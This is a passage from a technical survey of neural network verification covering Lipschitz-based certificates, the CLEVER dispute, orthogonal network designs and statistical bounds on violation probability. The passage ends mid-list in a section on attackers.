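The loosest relaxation has become the standard one for training. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that tighter relaxations do not necessarily lead to better certified training. How tightly a relaxation bounds a finished network is therefore a poor guide to how well it works as a training objective.

A 2020 result shows that networks which intervals can certify are universal approximators, meaning they can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This guarantees that a suitable network exists, but it might be enormous and training might never find it. However, researchers proved in 2022 that robustness certified by intervals has fundamental limits.

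*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) asks whether better single-neuron relaxations have the same limits. For functions of one variable made of straight pieces, it finds no fundamental obstacle. With two variables, one appears in a very simple function, the larger of two numbers. A network can compute it as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output can't exceed 1. But the ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line of its relaxation is 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.5. The bound on the output becomes 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Mao and colleagues explain that no ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation, so rewriting the network can't fix this in general.

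Mao and colleagues show that a relaxation with joint constraints gives exact bounds for a simple network that computes the maximum, even with many inputs. But a property can be certified without exact bounds. If a network's true margin is 2, a lower bound of 1.5 still proves the property, so certified training can succeed by enlarging margins as well as by tightening bounds.

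## Smoothness: what must be assumed, measured or built in

Running a network on a finite number of inputs proves nothing about the inputs in between, unless something limits how far the output can move between them. With such a limit, tests can add up to a proof. The argument has three premises:

1. Every input in the region X lies within distance r of a checked point.
2. The output at each checked point is at least m.
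3. The output changes at a rate of at most L, so |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in X.

Any input x in X has a checked point z within distance r, so

f(x) ≥ f(z) − L‖x − z‖ ≥ m − Lr

If m is greater than Lr, the output is positive on the whole region. When f is a classifier's margin, this proves that every input in the region gets the correct label.

Establishing the second premise is easy, because it only takes a run of the network at each point. The trouble comes from the other two. A network with one input between 0 and 1 and three ReLUs shows why the third premise matters:

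f(x) = 1 − 30·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 60·ReLU(x − 0.55) − 30·ReLU(x − 0.6)

The output is 1 everywhere except between 0.5 and 0.6, where it drops to −0.5 and comes back up. It is exactly 1 at the eleven points 0, 0.1, ..., 1, so testing only these points misses the dip. Every point in the interval is within r = 0.05 of a tested point. The slope inside the dip is 30, so L = 30 and Lr = 1.5, which exceeds m = 1, and the argument rightly gives no certificate. But someone who believed that L was 10 would get Lr = 0.5 and certify a false property.

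### Global and local Lipschitz constants

The smallest L that satisfies the third premise is the Lipschitz constant of f on X, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. It is the largest value that the ratio

|f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

approaches or reaches over all pairs of different inputs in X. If X is the whole input space, the constant is global. If X is a smaller region, such as a neighbourhood, the constant is local and may be much smaller. A proof doesn't need the exact constant, since any larger number also satisfies the premise. An underestimate can make the proof wrong.

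A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so its Lipschitz constant on a convex region is the slope of the steepest piece there. For the l-infinity norm, the slope of a linear function is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Of the four pieces in the two-neuron example, one is flat and the other three, such as 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, have a slope of 2, so the global constant is 2.

Listing the pieces is impossible for a large network. Multiplying the constants of the layers takes little computation and gives an upper bound instead. If one layer at most doubles a change and the next at most triples it, the change can grow at most sixfold. In l-infinity, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. Both layers of the example have a constant of 2, and a ReLU has a constant of 1, so the product is 4.

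At the origin y = 2.5, so L = 4 certifies a radius of 2.5/4 = 0.625. The exact constant certifies 2.5/2 = 1.25, which is the true distance to failure because y = 0 at (1.25, 0). The product is twice the exact constant because it is calculated as if both hidden sums could change at the full rate together. Interval bounds have the same flaw, and on the square of radius 1 both methods give a lower bound of 2.5 − 4 = −1.5.

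Even the exact global constant can be pessimistic. Around (−1, 0), it again certifies a radius of 1.25, although the nearest failure is 1.75 away, at (0.75, 1.75). The output doesn't change within 0.5 of (−1, 0), so the local constant there is zero.

For a classifier with several scores, *Lipschitz Thinking* gives a certified radius in the l2 norm of

margin(x) / (√2 · L)

where L is the constant of the whole list of scores. A change of size ε in the input moves this list by at most Lε. The most harmful move lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by the same amount, Lε/√2 each, so the gap shrinks by √2·Lε. If the network that scored "seven" at 4.1 and "one" at 3.2 had L = 1, its answer would be certain within a radius of about 0.64.

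### The number of points

In the two-neuron example, checking one point with the exact constant is enough to cover the whole square. The origin is within r = 1 of every input, so the lower bound is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. With L = 4, a single point fails. A four-by-four grid also fails because its lower bound is exactly zero, but a five-by-five grid gives 0.1 and proves the property.

So doubling L raised the number of points from 1 to 25 in two dimensions. In high dimensions, the increase makes covering infeasible. Halving the spacing of a grid over 784 pixels multiplies the number of points by 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. Counting only the finite set of images with 256 brightness levels per pixel doesn't help much, because changing each pixel by at most one level already allows up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images.

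The l2 norm adds a further difficulty because the centre of a grid cell is far from its corners. With a grid spacing of τ in n dimensions, this distance is ½√n·τ, or 14τ for an MNIST image.

In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) use the covering argument to prove a theorem about the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the margin at every grid point is large enough compared with the Lipschitz constants and the grid spacing, the nearest adversarial example on the grid is at most half a cell's diagonal farther from the image than the nearest one anywhere. Their tool searches outwards from the image without having to visit the whole grid at once, and its lower bound on the distance rises as it searches.

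The theorem takes the Lipschitz constants as given. Even with these constants, the search is slow. For one MNIST image of a 4, Wu and colleagues found an adversarial example at an l2 distance of 2.84 but could prove safety only up to 0.012. The nearest adversarial example could be at any distance between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 200. Single steps of the search for the lower bound took minutes at first and hours later.

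### Smoothness assumed: ladders and minimal manipulations

DLV, the tool of Huang and colleagues, also searches a region point by point, but it replaces the Lipschitz constant with a different assumption. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses a region around an image.
2. The user or the tool chooses a set of manipulations. Each one adds a fixed step to some coordinates, or subtracts it.
3. Starting from the image, the tool applies one manipulation after another until it leaves the region. The points it passes through form a ladder.
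4. The tool explores every possible ladder. If the class never changes on any of them, the network is safe with respect to these manipulations.

Checking only the points that manipulations reach gives a weaker guarantee than safety throughout the region. Huang and colleagues prove that the two guarantees are equivalent if every manipulation is minimal. A manipulation from a to b is minimal if every point that smaller steps could reach on the way has the same class as a or b. Any such point that differs in class from a must therefore share b's class, so checking a and b is enough to detect the change.

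Suppose the sign of the output decides the class in the network with the dip. A step from 0.5 to 0.6 is not minimal, because the output is positive at both ends but negative at 0.55. With steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1, every point checked would have the same class, and the verdict would be "safe". Steps of 0.05 would include the counterexample at 0.55.

Huang and colleagues show the same failure on a network trained to separate points above a curve from points below it. They took a square region centred on one input and checked that input and eight points around it. All nine had the same class, although the curve ran through the region. DLV then moved to the first hidden layer, chose finer steps there and found an input of the other class.

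DLV uses this refinement from layer to layer to compensate for manipulations that may not be minimal. The refinement gives no guarantee, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm minimality for a large network. For digital images, a step of one brightness level is minimal because no level lies in between, but a search with steps that small takes far too long.

In practice, DLV covers only part of a region. For a photograph of a street sign from the ImageNet collection, it reported no change of class after manipulating 20,000 of the 3,211,264 neurons in the second layer, and only in whole steps of 1. To make the search much shorter, DLV also divides the neurons into small groups and assumes that the groups act independently. A "safe" verdict under these conditions gives little information about the rest of the region. DLV's counterexamples don't depend on these assumptions.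 It found one for 98 percent of 500 MNIST images when it could change up to 450 neurons.

### Verifiers that read the weights

Reluplex, the mixed-integer solvers and the relaxation-based methods need no assumption about what happens between checked points. They use the network's weights to compute or soundly bound its possible outputs over the whole region. For the network with the dip, an exact verifier would minimise each of the four linear pieces and find the value −0.5 at x = 0.55. ReLU networks always have a finite Lipschitz constant, but these verifiers don't need its value.

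Huang and colleagues noted that Reluplex could handle continuous regions directly, but they considered the benefit unclear and doubted that encoding the full network would scale beyond a few hundred ReLUs. The mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues later handled networks with many more ReLUs.

Still, unstable neurons slow all these verifiers down, whereas a method that relies on a Lipschitz constant L can treat the network as a black box. Its running time depends mainly on how many inputs vary, but it needs a trustworthy value of L.

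### Computing the constant

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is about as hard as exact verification, since both require a search through the activation patterns. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that the problem is NP-hard for the l2 norm, even with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) finds that the l2 problem stays hard for networks that can compute only convex functions.

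Approximating the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, show this for the l1 and l-infinity norms, even when the estimate may be off by a factor nearly proportional to the input dimension. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor for networks with two hidden layers unless P = NP.

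Estimating a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant to within any factor, however large, is NP-hard. Suppose we add a final ReLU to the output of a network with one hidden layer and no biases. If the original output is never positive, the new network always outputs zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. An estimate within any factor would distinguish these two cases, and deciding whether the original output can be positive is already NP-hard.

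As with verification, these results don't rule out success on particular networks. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes exact global and local Lipschitz constants by branch and bound for piecewise-linear networks. The user can stop the computation early and still get guaranteed upper and lower bounds, and the upper bound is enough for a certificate.

LipSDP, a method from 2019, gets upper bounds in the l2 norm from a semidefinite program. Suppose two inputs to the network make the sum going into a ReLU differ by Δz and its output differ by Δh. Since the slope of a ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, Δh lies between 0 and Δz, and therefore

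Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0

LipSDP combines these inequalities for all neurons with the network's weights and looks for the smallest L that follows from them. The result can be much smaller than the product of the layer constants, because LipSDP accounts for how the weights of successive layers line up. It is still only an upper bound, since the inequalities also allow changes that the network can't produce. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* cites 2026 work by Kuang and colleagues on families of networks for which semidefinite bounds fail.

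### Searching with a sawtooth

A Lipschitz constant can also help choose which points to check. DeepGO, which Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) describe in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, searches for the minimum of a network's output by checking points where the output could still be low.

For a one-dimensional input, DeepGO evaluates the network at both ends of an interval and draws a line down into the interval from each value with slope K, where K is at least the Lipschitz constant L. The output can't go below these lines, so the point where they meet gives a lower bound. DeepGO evaluates the network there, draws two new lines, and repeats this at the lowest remaining meeting point. The lines form a sawtooth that gets closer to the true curve as DeepGO evaluates more points.

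Take the two-neuron example with x₂ fixed at 0, so that y = 2.5 for negative x₁ and y = 2.5 − 2x₁ otherwise. With K = 4, the search goes like this:

| Point checked | y at that point | Lower bound so far |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 2.5 and 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.25 |
| −0.3125 | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.8125 | 0.875 | 0.3125 |

Five evaluations prove that y is positive along the whole segment, even though K is twice the true constant.

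With several inputs, DeepGO nests the searches: each time the search over x₁ needs a value, the tool runs a complete search over x₂, and so on down to the last input. If every search took ten steps, eight inputs would need up to 100 million evaluations. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the method can handle state-of-the-art networks but only a limited number of changing inputs.

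On six networks with two inputs and up to 1,000 neurons, DeepGO took about five seconds on average, while Reluplex timed out on four. For MNIST images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, Ruan and colleagues let only eight pixels vary, but over their full range from black to white. In one case, the network's confidence that the image showed a 0 was 99.95 percent and could not fall below 74.36 percent. No other class could overtake it, so the network was safe against any change to those eight pixels.

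These guarantees hold only if K is at least L. Setting K to the product of the layer constants would ensure this, but it makes the teeth deep and the search slow. Ruan and colleagues also describe a practical rule that sets K to the steepest slope between neighbouring points checked so far, times a factor slightly above 1. They argue that the search still converges because K will exceed L as the number of points goes to infinity.

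A real search stops after finitely many points, when K may still be too small, so the lower bound is an estimate rather than a proof. For example, if the search had checked the network with the dip only at points outside the dip, every measured slope would be zero, while the true constant is 30. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) sets K by the same rule.

### CLEVER and the dispute about it

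CLEVER estimates a local Lipschitz constant for networks too large for exact methods. Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). For an image x₀ with predicted class c and a wrong class j, it uses the score difference g = s_c − s_j and takes these steps:

1. Draw random points within a chosen distance R of the image, and compute the size of g's gradient at each one.
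2. Keep the largest value.
3. Repeat this for many batches, which gives a list of maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list. This distribution has a highest possible value, which serves as the estimate of L.
5. Divide g(x₀) by the estimate. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

The fourth step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst possible flood from yearly records. The true maximum is probably somewhat higher than any value in the sample, and the distribution of the sampled values provides an estimate of how much higher.

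Goodfellow (2018) objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. An attack that finds an adversarial example gives an upper limit on the safe radius. Security requires a lower limit, but CLEVER can overestimate the safe radius, as can a failed attack.

His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network. The function rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels per unit, which hardly affects the image. Its slope is zero except at the jumps, where random points almost never land. All the sampled gradients are therefore zero, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and perfectly robust.

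A staircase function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so it arguably falls outside what CLEVER was designed for. Goodfellow therefore replaces the jumps with very steep ramps, which give the function a finite constant. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a point on one as small as desired, so CLEVER can miss them. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants would not miss the ramps, because their steepness would make the product enormous.

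He also argues that rounding can flatten gradients by accident. A sigmoid whose input is far from zero may have a slope so small that the computer stores it as zero. CLEVER cannot detect this, so someone who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

In their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng and colleagues point out that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know whether the network contains a staircase. The designers can include the staircase when they compute the network's output, but compute gradients as if it left the image unchanged. Weng and colleagues also take gradients of the raw scores, which avoids the flat parts of the softmax.

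They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, with 100 images and two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients: coarser colours and JPEG compression. For the runner-up class, the average scores were:

| Preprocessing | Average CLEVER score (l2) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.142 |
| Coarser colours | 0.102 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 |

Neither kind of preprocessing made the network look more robust. All three scores were also below 0.206, the average distance at which a strong attack succeeded against the same images.

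The reply answers the staircase objection when the designer knows about the staircase, but it doesn't answer the more general objection. A score below the attack's distance is consistent with a valid lower bound but doesn't establish one, since the true safe radius could be smaller than both. Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as an estimated lower bound. Their paper also proposes a second version, which measures the slope at the image but still relies on random samples to estimate how quickly the slope can change nearby. CLEVER may be useful for comparing networks, but it is not a certificate in either the formal or the statistical sense, because nobody can state the probability that a given score is too high.

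### Smoothness built in

Engineers can build a network whose constant L they know in advance, instead of measuring it once the network is finished. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, so L is at most 1. The certified radius in l2 is then the margin divided by √2, and computing it takes a single run of the network.

Dividing each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor is one way to enforce the limit, but doing this to a finished network doesn't increase the certified radius. In the l2 norm, both layers of the two-neuron example have a factor of √2. Dividing both by it, with the biases scaled to match, halves L from 2 to 1 but also halves the output at the origin from 2.5 to 1.25, so the certified radius stays at 1.25. The network has to learn large margins with the limit applied, so the training objective penalises any image whose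 margin is less than √2 times the target radius.

The product of the layer constants must also be close to the true constant. In the example, it is too large by a factor of 2 for the l-infinity norm but exact for l2. The first layer's matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix. Orthogonal matrices preserve all lengths, so this layer stretches every direction by √2. A matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others can make the product too large, because the next layer may shrink the direction that this one stretches most. This is why most designs use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weights.

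*Lipschitz Thinking* describes three ways to obtain them. The oldest adds a penalty to the training objective when a weight matrix W departs from WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. This keeps the weights close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee a strict limit.

Another way is to train an unrestricted square matrix θ and compute the weights from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as exp(θ − θᵀ). For a two-by-two matrix, this formula gives a rotation whose angle is determined by θ. Evaluating the formula at every training step adds time.

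The third way changes the training algorithm so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use this method to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They approximate the matrix exponential in each update with a few matrix multiplications, which is accurate because the updates are small. After each pass through the data, they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

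LipNeXt also avoids ordinary convolutions, the sliding filters that combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged, which keeps the slope at 1 or −1, whereas a ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs.

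The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a leading design from 2025. The figures are percentages of test images, and the radii are in l2.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Correct on unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 plus generated images | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
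| CIFAR-10 plus generated images | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet plus generated images | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | not given |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | not given |

LipNeXt had the best results in this comparison at almost every radius, but its gains in certified accuracy were modest for the increase in size. On ImageNet, it had 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, and its certified accuracy was only half a percentage point higher, although BRONet was trained with generated images. An older design, AOL, certified 49.0 percent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255 without training on generated images. This was more than either network in the table, but AOL classified only 71.6 percent of unaltered images correctly.

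The radii are small. A radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 of the 255 levels in one colour value of one pixel, or of about two-thirds of a level in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

Larger radii greatly reduce accuracy. When Hu and colleagues trained their largest ImageNet network for a radius of 1, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 57.0 to 41.0 percent. It certified 22.4 percent of images, compared with 14.2 percent for the best earlier network of this kind. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers get well over 80 percent of unaltered images right, so the loss of accuracy is a much bigger drawback than the computation. One pass through the training data took 17.8 minutes for the two-billion-parameter network on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet.

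The approach also works for tasks other than labelling whole images. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) builds a constrained version of DeepLabV3, a convolutional network that labels every pixel, and reports only a limited increase in training time. It does not cover networks that use attention, the central mechanism in transformers.

Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The function x² has none for the same reason, since its slope, 2x, grows without limit. A local constant exists on a bounded set of inputs, but it may be too large to give a useful radius. Researchers have replaced the product with other measures of similarity, such as a negative squared distance, for which a global constant exists, although it grows with the length of the input sequence. According to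 *Lipschitz Thinking*, no transformer was known as of October 2026 to have been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

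## Sampling: bounding how often a property fails

Even without a Lipschitz constant, tests can show that a property rarely fails. For a condition ψ, a network f and a distribution D over the inputs, the violation probability is

p = the probability that ψ(f(x)) is false for a random input x from D

Take the two-neuron example with the stricter property y ≥ 0.6. The true minimum of y is 0.5, so the property is false. It fails where x₁ is above 0.95 and in two tiny triangles next to that strip, which together make up 2.56 percent of the square. If D is uniform on the square, p is therefore 0.0256. The chance that 100 independent random inputs miss every failure is

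(1 − 0.0256)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.075

So about one tester in 13 would see 100 clean results from a network that breaks the property.

### What a clean run is worth

A clean run doesn't show that p is zero, but it makes large values of p implausible. If p were 5 percent, 100 samples would all pass only 0.6 percent of the time. At p = 2.95 percent, they would all pass 5 percent of the time. A tester who sees 100 clean samples can therefore state, with 95 percent confidence, that p is at most 2.95 percent. For n clean samples the bound is

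1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In the example, the bound is correct because 2.56 is less than 2.95, although the tester never saw a failure.

If k of the n samples fail, the exact bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5 percent of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n samples. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. With 100 samples, the bound is 4.66 percent for one failure and 7.57 percent for three.

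The violation probability p is a fixed property of the network and the input distribution, while the confidence level describes the test procedure. At 95 percent confidence, if many people repeated the procedure, at least 95 percent of them would get a bound no lower than p. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples than lowering the bound. Going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence changes the bound from 3/n to 6.9/n, so keeping the same bound takes 2.3 times as many samples. Lowering the bound by a factor of 1,000 takes 1,000 times as many.

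This arithmetic doesn't depend on the network's weights, size or smoothness, so it also applies to a language model's answers to sampled prompts. It requires independent samples from the stated distribution, and testers can easily break that condition. Successive frames of a video are not independent, so 3,000 frames from one drive provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent samples. Points that an algorithm spreads evenly over a region aren't independent either. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, tests such points and then searches around the most promising ones. It returns "unsat" if it finds no violation, but these verdicts have no stated error probability, and its developer, in the report by Ladner and colleagues, calls them "high-confidence but unsound".

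The choice of distribution matters as much as independence. In 784 dimensions, more than 99 percent of an l2 ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.6 percent of its radius, so a tester who samples uniformly from the ball hardly ever tries a small change.

### Estimating rare failures

If p is one in a billion, a tester needs about a billion samples to see a single failure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multilevel splitting, a technique from around 1950, to estimate such probabilities with less work. The technique breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones. In the two-neuron example, a tenth of the square has y below about 0.87, and 25.6 percent of that tenth has y below 0.6, so y is below 0.6 on 2.56 percent of the square.

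The algorithm finds its thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw N random inputs and rank them by how close they come to violating the property.
2. Set a threshold that only the closest tenth reach, and discard the others.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy in many small random steps, and reject any step that would take it back across the threshold. This spreads the copies out over the inputs beyond the threshold. (If D isn't uniform, the rule for accepting a step also takes D into account.)
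5. Repeat from the ranking until the threshold reaches an actual violation, then multiply the fractions that survived at each level.

Nine levels are enough for a probability of one in a billion. Webb and colleagues mostly used 10,000 inputs and sometimes 1,000 or more steps per level.

The first test of multilevel splitting used 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already established that 172 of the properties fail and 328 hold. Multilevel splitting found a counterexample for all 172 and estimated a failure rate of zero for all 328. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per run, compared with three seconds for multilevel splitting. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, the two methods' estimates agreed wherever failures were common enough to compare.

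Any failing input that the algorithm finds is a real counterexample, but the probability it returns is an estimate, not a bound. In theory the estimate is unbiased if the inputs at every level are perfect random draws, but a limited number of steps only approximates this. When failures are extremely rare or absent, the algorithm stops and returns zero once its running product drops below a preset limit. In one experiment this limit was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is far smaller than any binomial bound that a feasible number of independent samples could support.

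An estimate of zero can also be badly wrong, because the thresholds have to lead the inputs towards the failures. The one-input network from earlier outputs 1 everywhere except in a dip between 0.5 and 0.6. If the dip were a million times narrower, 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly all give exactly 1, so ranking them by output could not lead towards the dip. The binomial bound from the same 10,000 samples, 0.03 percent, would still be correct.

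The estimates are most informative for networks that are known to fail, where a verifier can only return "violated". Webb and colleagues tracked a network during training meant to make it withstand l-infinity changes of up to 0.1 to MNIST images. Failures at a radius of 0.2 became rarer as training went on, but those at 0.3 began to increase after about 20 passes through the data.

### Testing against a threshold

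If a safety standard only requires p to stay below some limit, there is no need to estimate p itself. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that checks p against a limit. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. PROVERO should answer "yes" if p is at most θ and "no" if p is above θ + η, and in each case the chance of a wrong answer is at most δ. There is no guarantee if p is between θ and θ + η.

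The simplest approach is to estimate p to within η/2 and compare. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the standard formula that Baluta and colleagues take as their baseline requires 55 million samples. PROVERO saves most of these by asking easier questions first. To tell a p of at most θ₁ from a p above θ₂, it needs

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

samples. Telling 15 percent from 25 percent takes about 900, while telling 10 percent from 10.1 percent takes 4.6 million. PROVERO therefore starts with wide gaps on both sides of the threshold, and halves them only while the answer stays open. It also divides δ among the tests so that their errors don't add up to more than the user allowed. If p is really 0.3, it answers "no" after 4,246 samples.

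Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 image classifiers with between 3,000 and 50 million hidden units. It gave an answer in more than 95 percent of cases on MNIST and more than 98 percent on ImageNet. ERAN, a verifier based on relaxations, timed out on all five ImageNet networks. On the MNIST networks, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the images at l-infinity radii above 0.05, and PROVERO gave an answer in over 95 percent of the cases that ERAN could not decide.

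PROVERO solved an easier problem, though. One of its MNIST settings was θ = 0.0001 with η = 0.001. A "yes" then supports only the claim that p is at most θ + η = 0.0011, or about one failure in 900 inputs. That is 11 times the nominal threshold θ.

The savings also look larger than they are because the baseline draws far more samples than it needs. In this setting PROVERO used 80,424 samples on average, 687 times fewer than the baseline. But exact binomial probabilities would allow a much simpler test that draws 11,000 samples and answers "yes" if at most four fail. This test is wrong less than 1 percent of the time at p = 0.0001 and at p = 0.0011.

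### Conformal prediction of the outputs

A tester can also use the samples to set the limit. If the tester runs the two-neuron network on 100 random inputs and takes the smallest y as a lower limit, then with 95 percent confidence, at most 2.95 percent of all inputs produce a y below it. Conformal prediction extends this idea to networks with many outputs.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, apply it to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. A separate guarantee for each pixel would be useless here. A street scene of 720 by 960 pixels has 691,200 of them, and if each guarantee could fail with probability 0.001, the individual risks would add up to 691. The method instead encloses all the outputs in a single set:

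1. Draw 4,000 inputs, run the network on them, and take the smallest convex set that contains all the outputs.
2. Draw 8,000 more inputs. For each one, find the point in the convex set closest to the network's output, and record the error.
3. Sort the errors and take the second largest as the limit.
4. Enlarge the convex set by this limit, scaled for each output value.

To make this feasible, Hashemi and colleagues first compress the outputs to a few dimensions and count the compression loss as part of the error. The guarantee holds even if the convex set is bad, but the errors will be larger, and so will the final set, which may then be too large to prove anything.

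The guarantee again has two levels. Coverage is the probability that the output for a new random input lies in the enlarged set. Confidence is the probability that the 8,000 calibration inputs produce a set with at least that coverage. If the limit is the second largest of m errors, the confidence in a coverage of 1 − ε is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ − mε(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻¹

With m = 8,000 and ε = 0.001 this is 99.7 percent. It is the binomial calculation again, with one failure allowed.

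Hashemi and colleagues analysed networks with 5 to 15 million parameters for lung X-rays, retinal scans and street scenes, taking 6 to 18 minutes per image on average. They call a pixel robust if its original label has the highest score everywhere in the enlarged set. They drew the inputs from a chosen random distribution over brightness changes or small perturbations, so a pixel can count as robust even if one random change in 1,000 alters its label.

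NNV and its Python successor n2v, two Vanderbilt University tools in the 2026 competition, include a conformal mode for networks too large for their exact methods. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) used this mode to check three properties of an object detector, TinyYOLO, in about two minutes each. Setting both coverage and confidence at 99.9 percent required 9,230 calibration samples. The tool returned "unsat" for all three properties. They explain that the computed set may leave out some outputs, so the verdict holds only with the stated coverage and confidence. The competition's totals don't separate such verdicts from proofs.

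### Mapping the safe part of a region

A violation probability doesn't show where the failures are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, a tool that divides the input region into boxes and looks for those that seem free of failures. Computing the exact share of the region that is safe is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which is generally thought to be harder than finding one, so ε-ProVe samples 3,500 points in each box it tests. It labels the box safe if all the points satisfy the property and unsafe if they all violate it. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests both parts, down to a minimum size.

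In the two-neuron example with y ≥ 0.6, cutting along x₁ at 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 leaves four boxes without failures. These boxes cover 93.75 percent of the square, while 97.44 percent is actually safe. Further cuts would close most of the gap.

A "safe" box may still contain failures, but with 99.9 percent confidence for all the boxes together, they make up at most 0.5 percent of each one. For a single box, about 1,400 samples with no failures would be enough. The tool needs the other 2,100 because it may test thousands of boxes, and each test is another chance to be wrong.

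| Network and property | Safe share found by ε-ProVe | Time | Comparison | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2 inputs | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact) | 234 min |
| Small network, 2 inputs | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46% (exact) | 196 min |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (one million samples) | 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu, φ2 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (one million samples) | 0.6 s |

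Reluplex reported only that φ2 was violated on 35 networks, while the ACAS Xu result shows that on this network the property fails in less than 1 percent of the region. Plain sampling gives that number faster and more accurately, but ε-ProVe also produces a list of 2,462 boxes, which engineers could use to decide where a network needs retraining.

Marzari and colleagues also prove that ε-ProVe finds a minimum share of the truly safe area, but this guarantee weakens quickly with dimension. If the safe area consists of boxes at least k times as wide as the smallest box the tool will consider, the guaranteed share in d dimensions is

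((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

For k = 100, this is 96 percent with two inputs, 90 percent with ACAS Xu's five inputs, and 64 percent with the robot's 22 inputs.

### Attackers don't sample at random

All these methods face the same objection:

1. An attacker chooses the input instead of drawing it from D.
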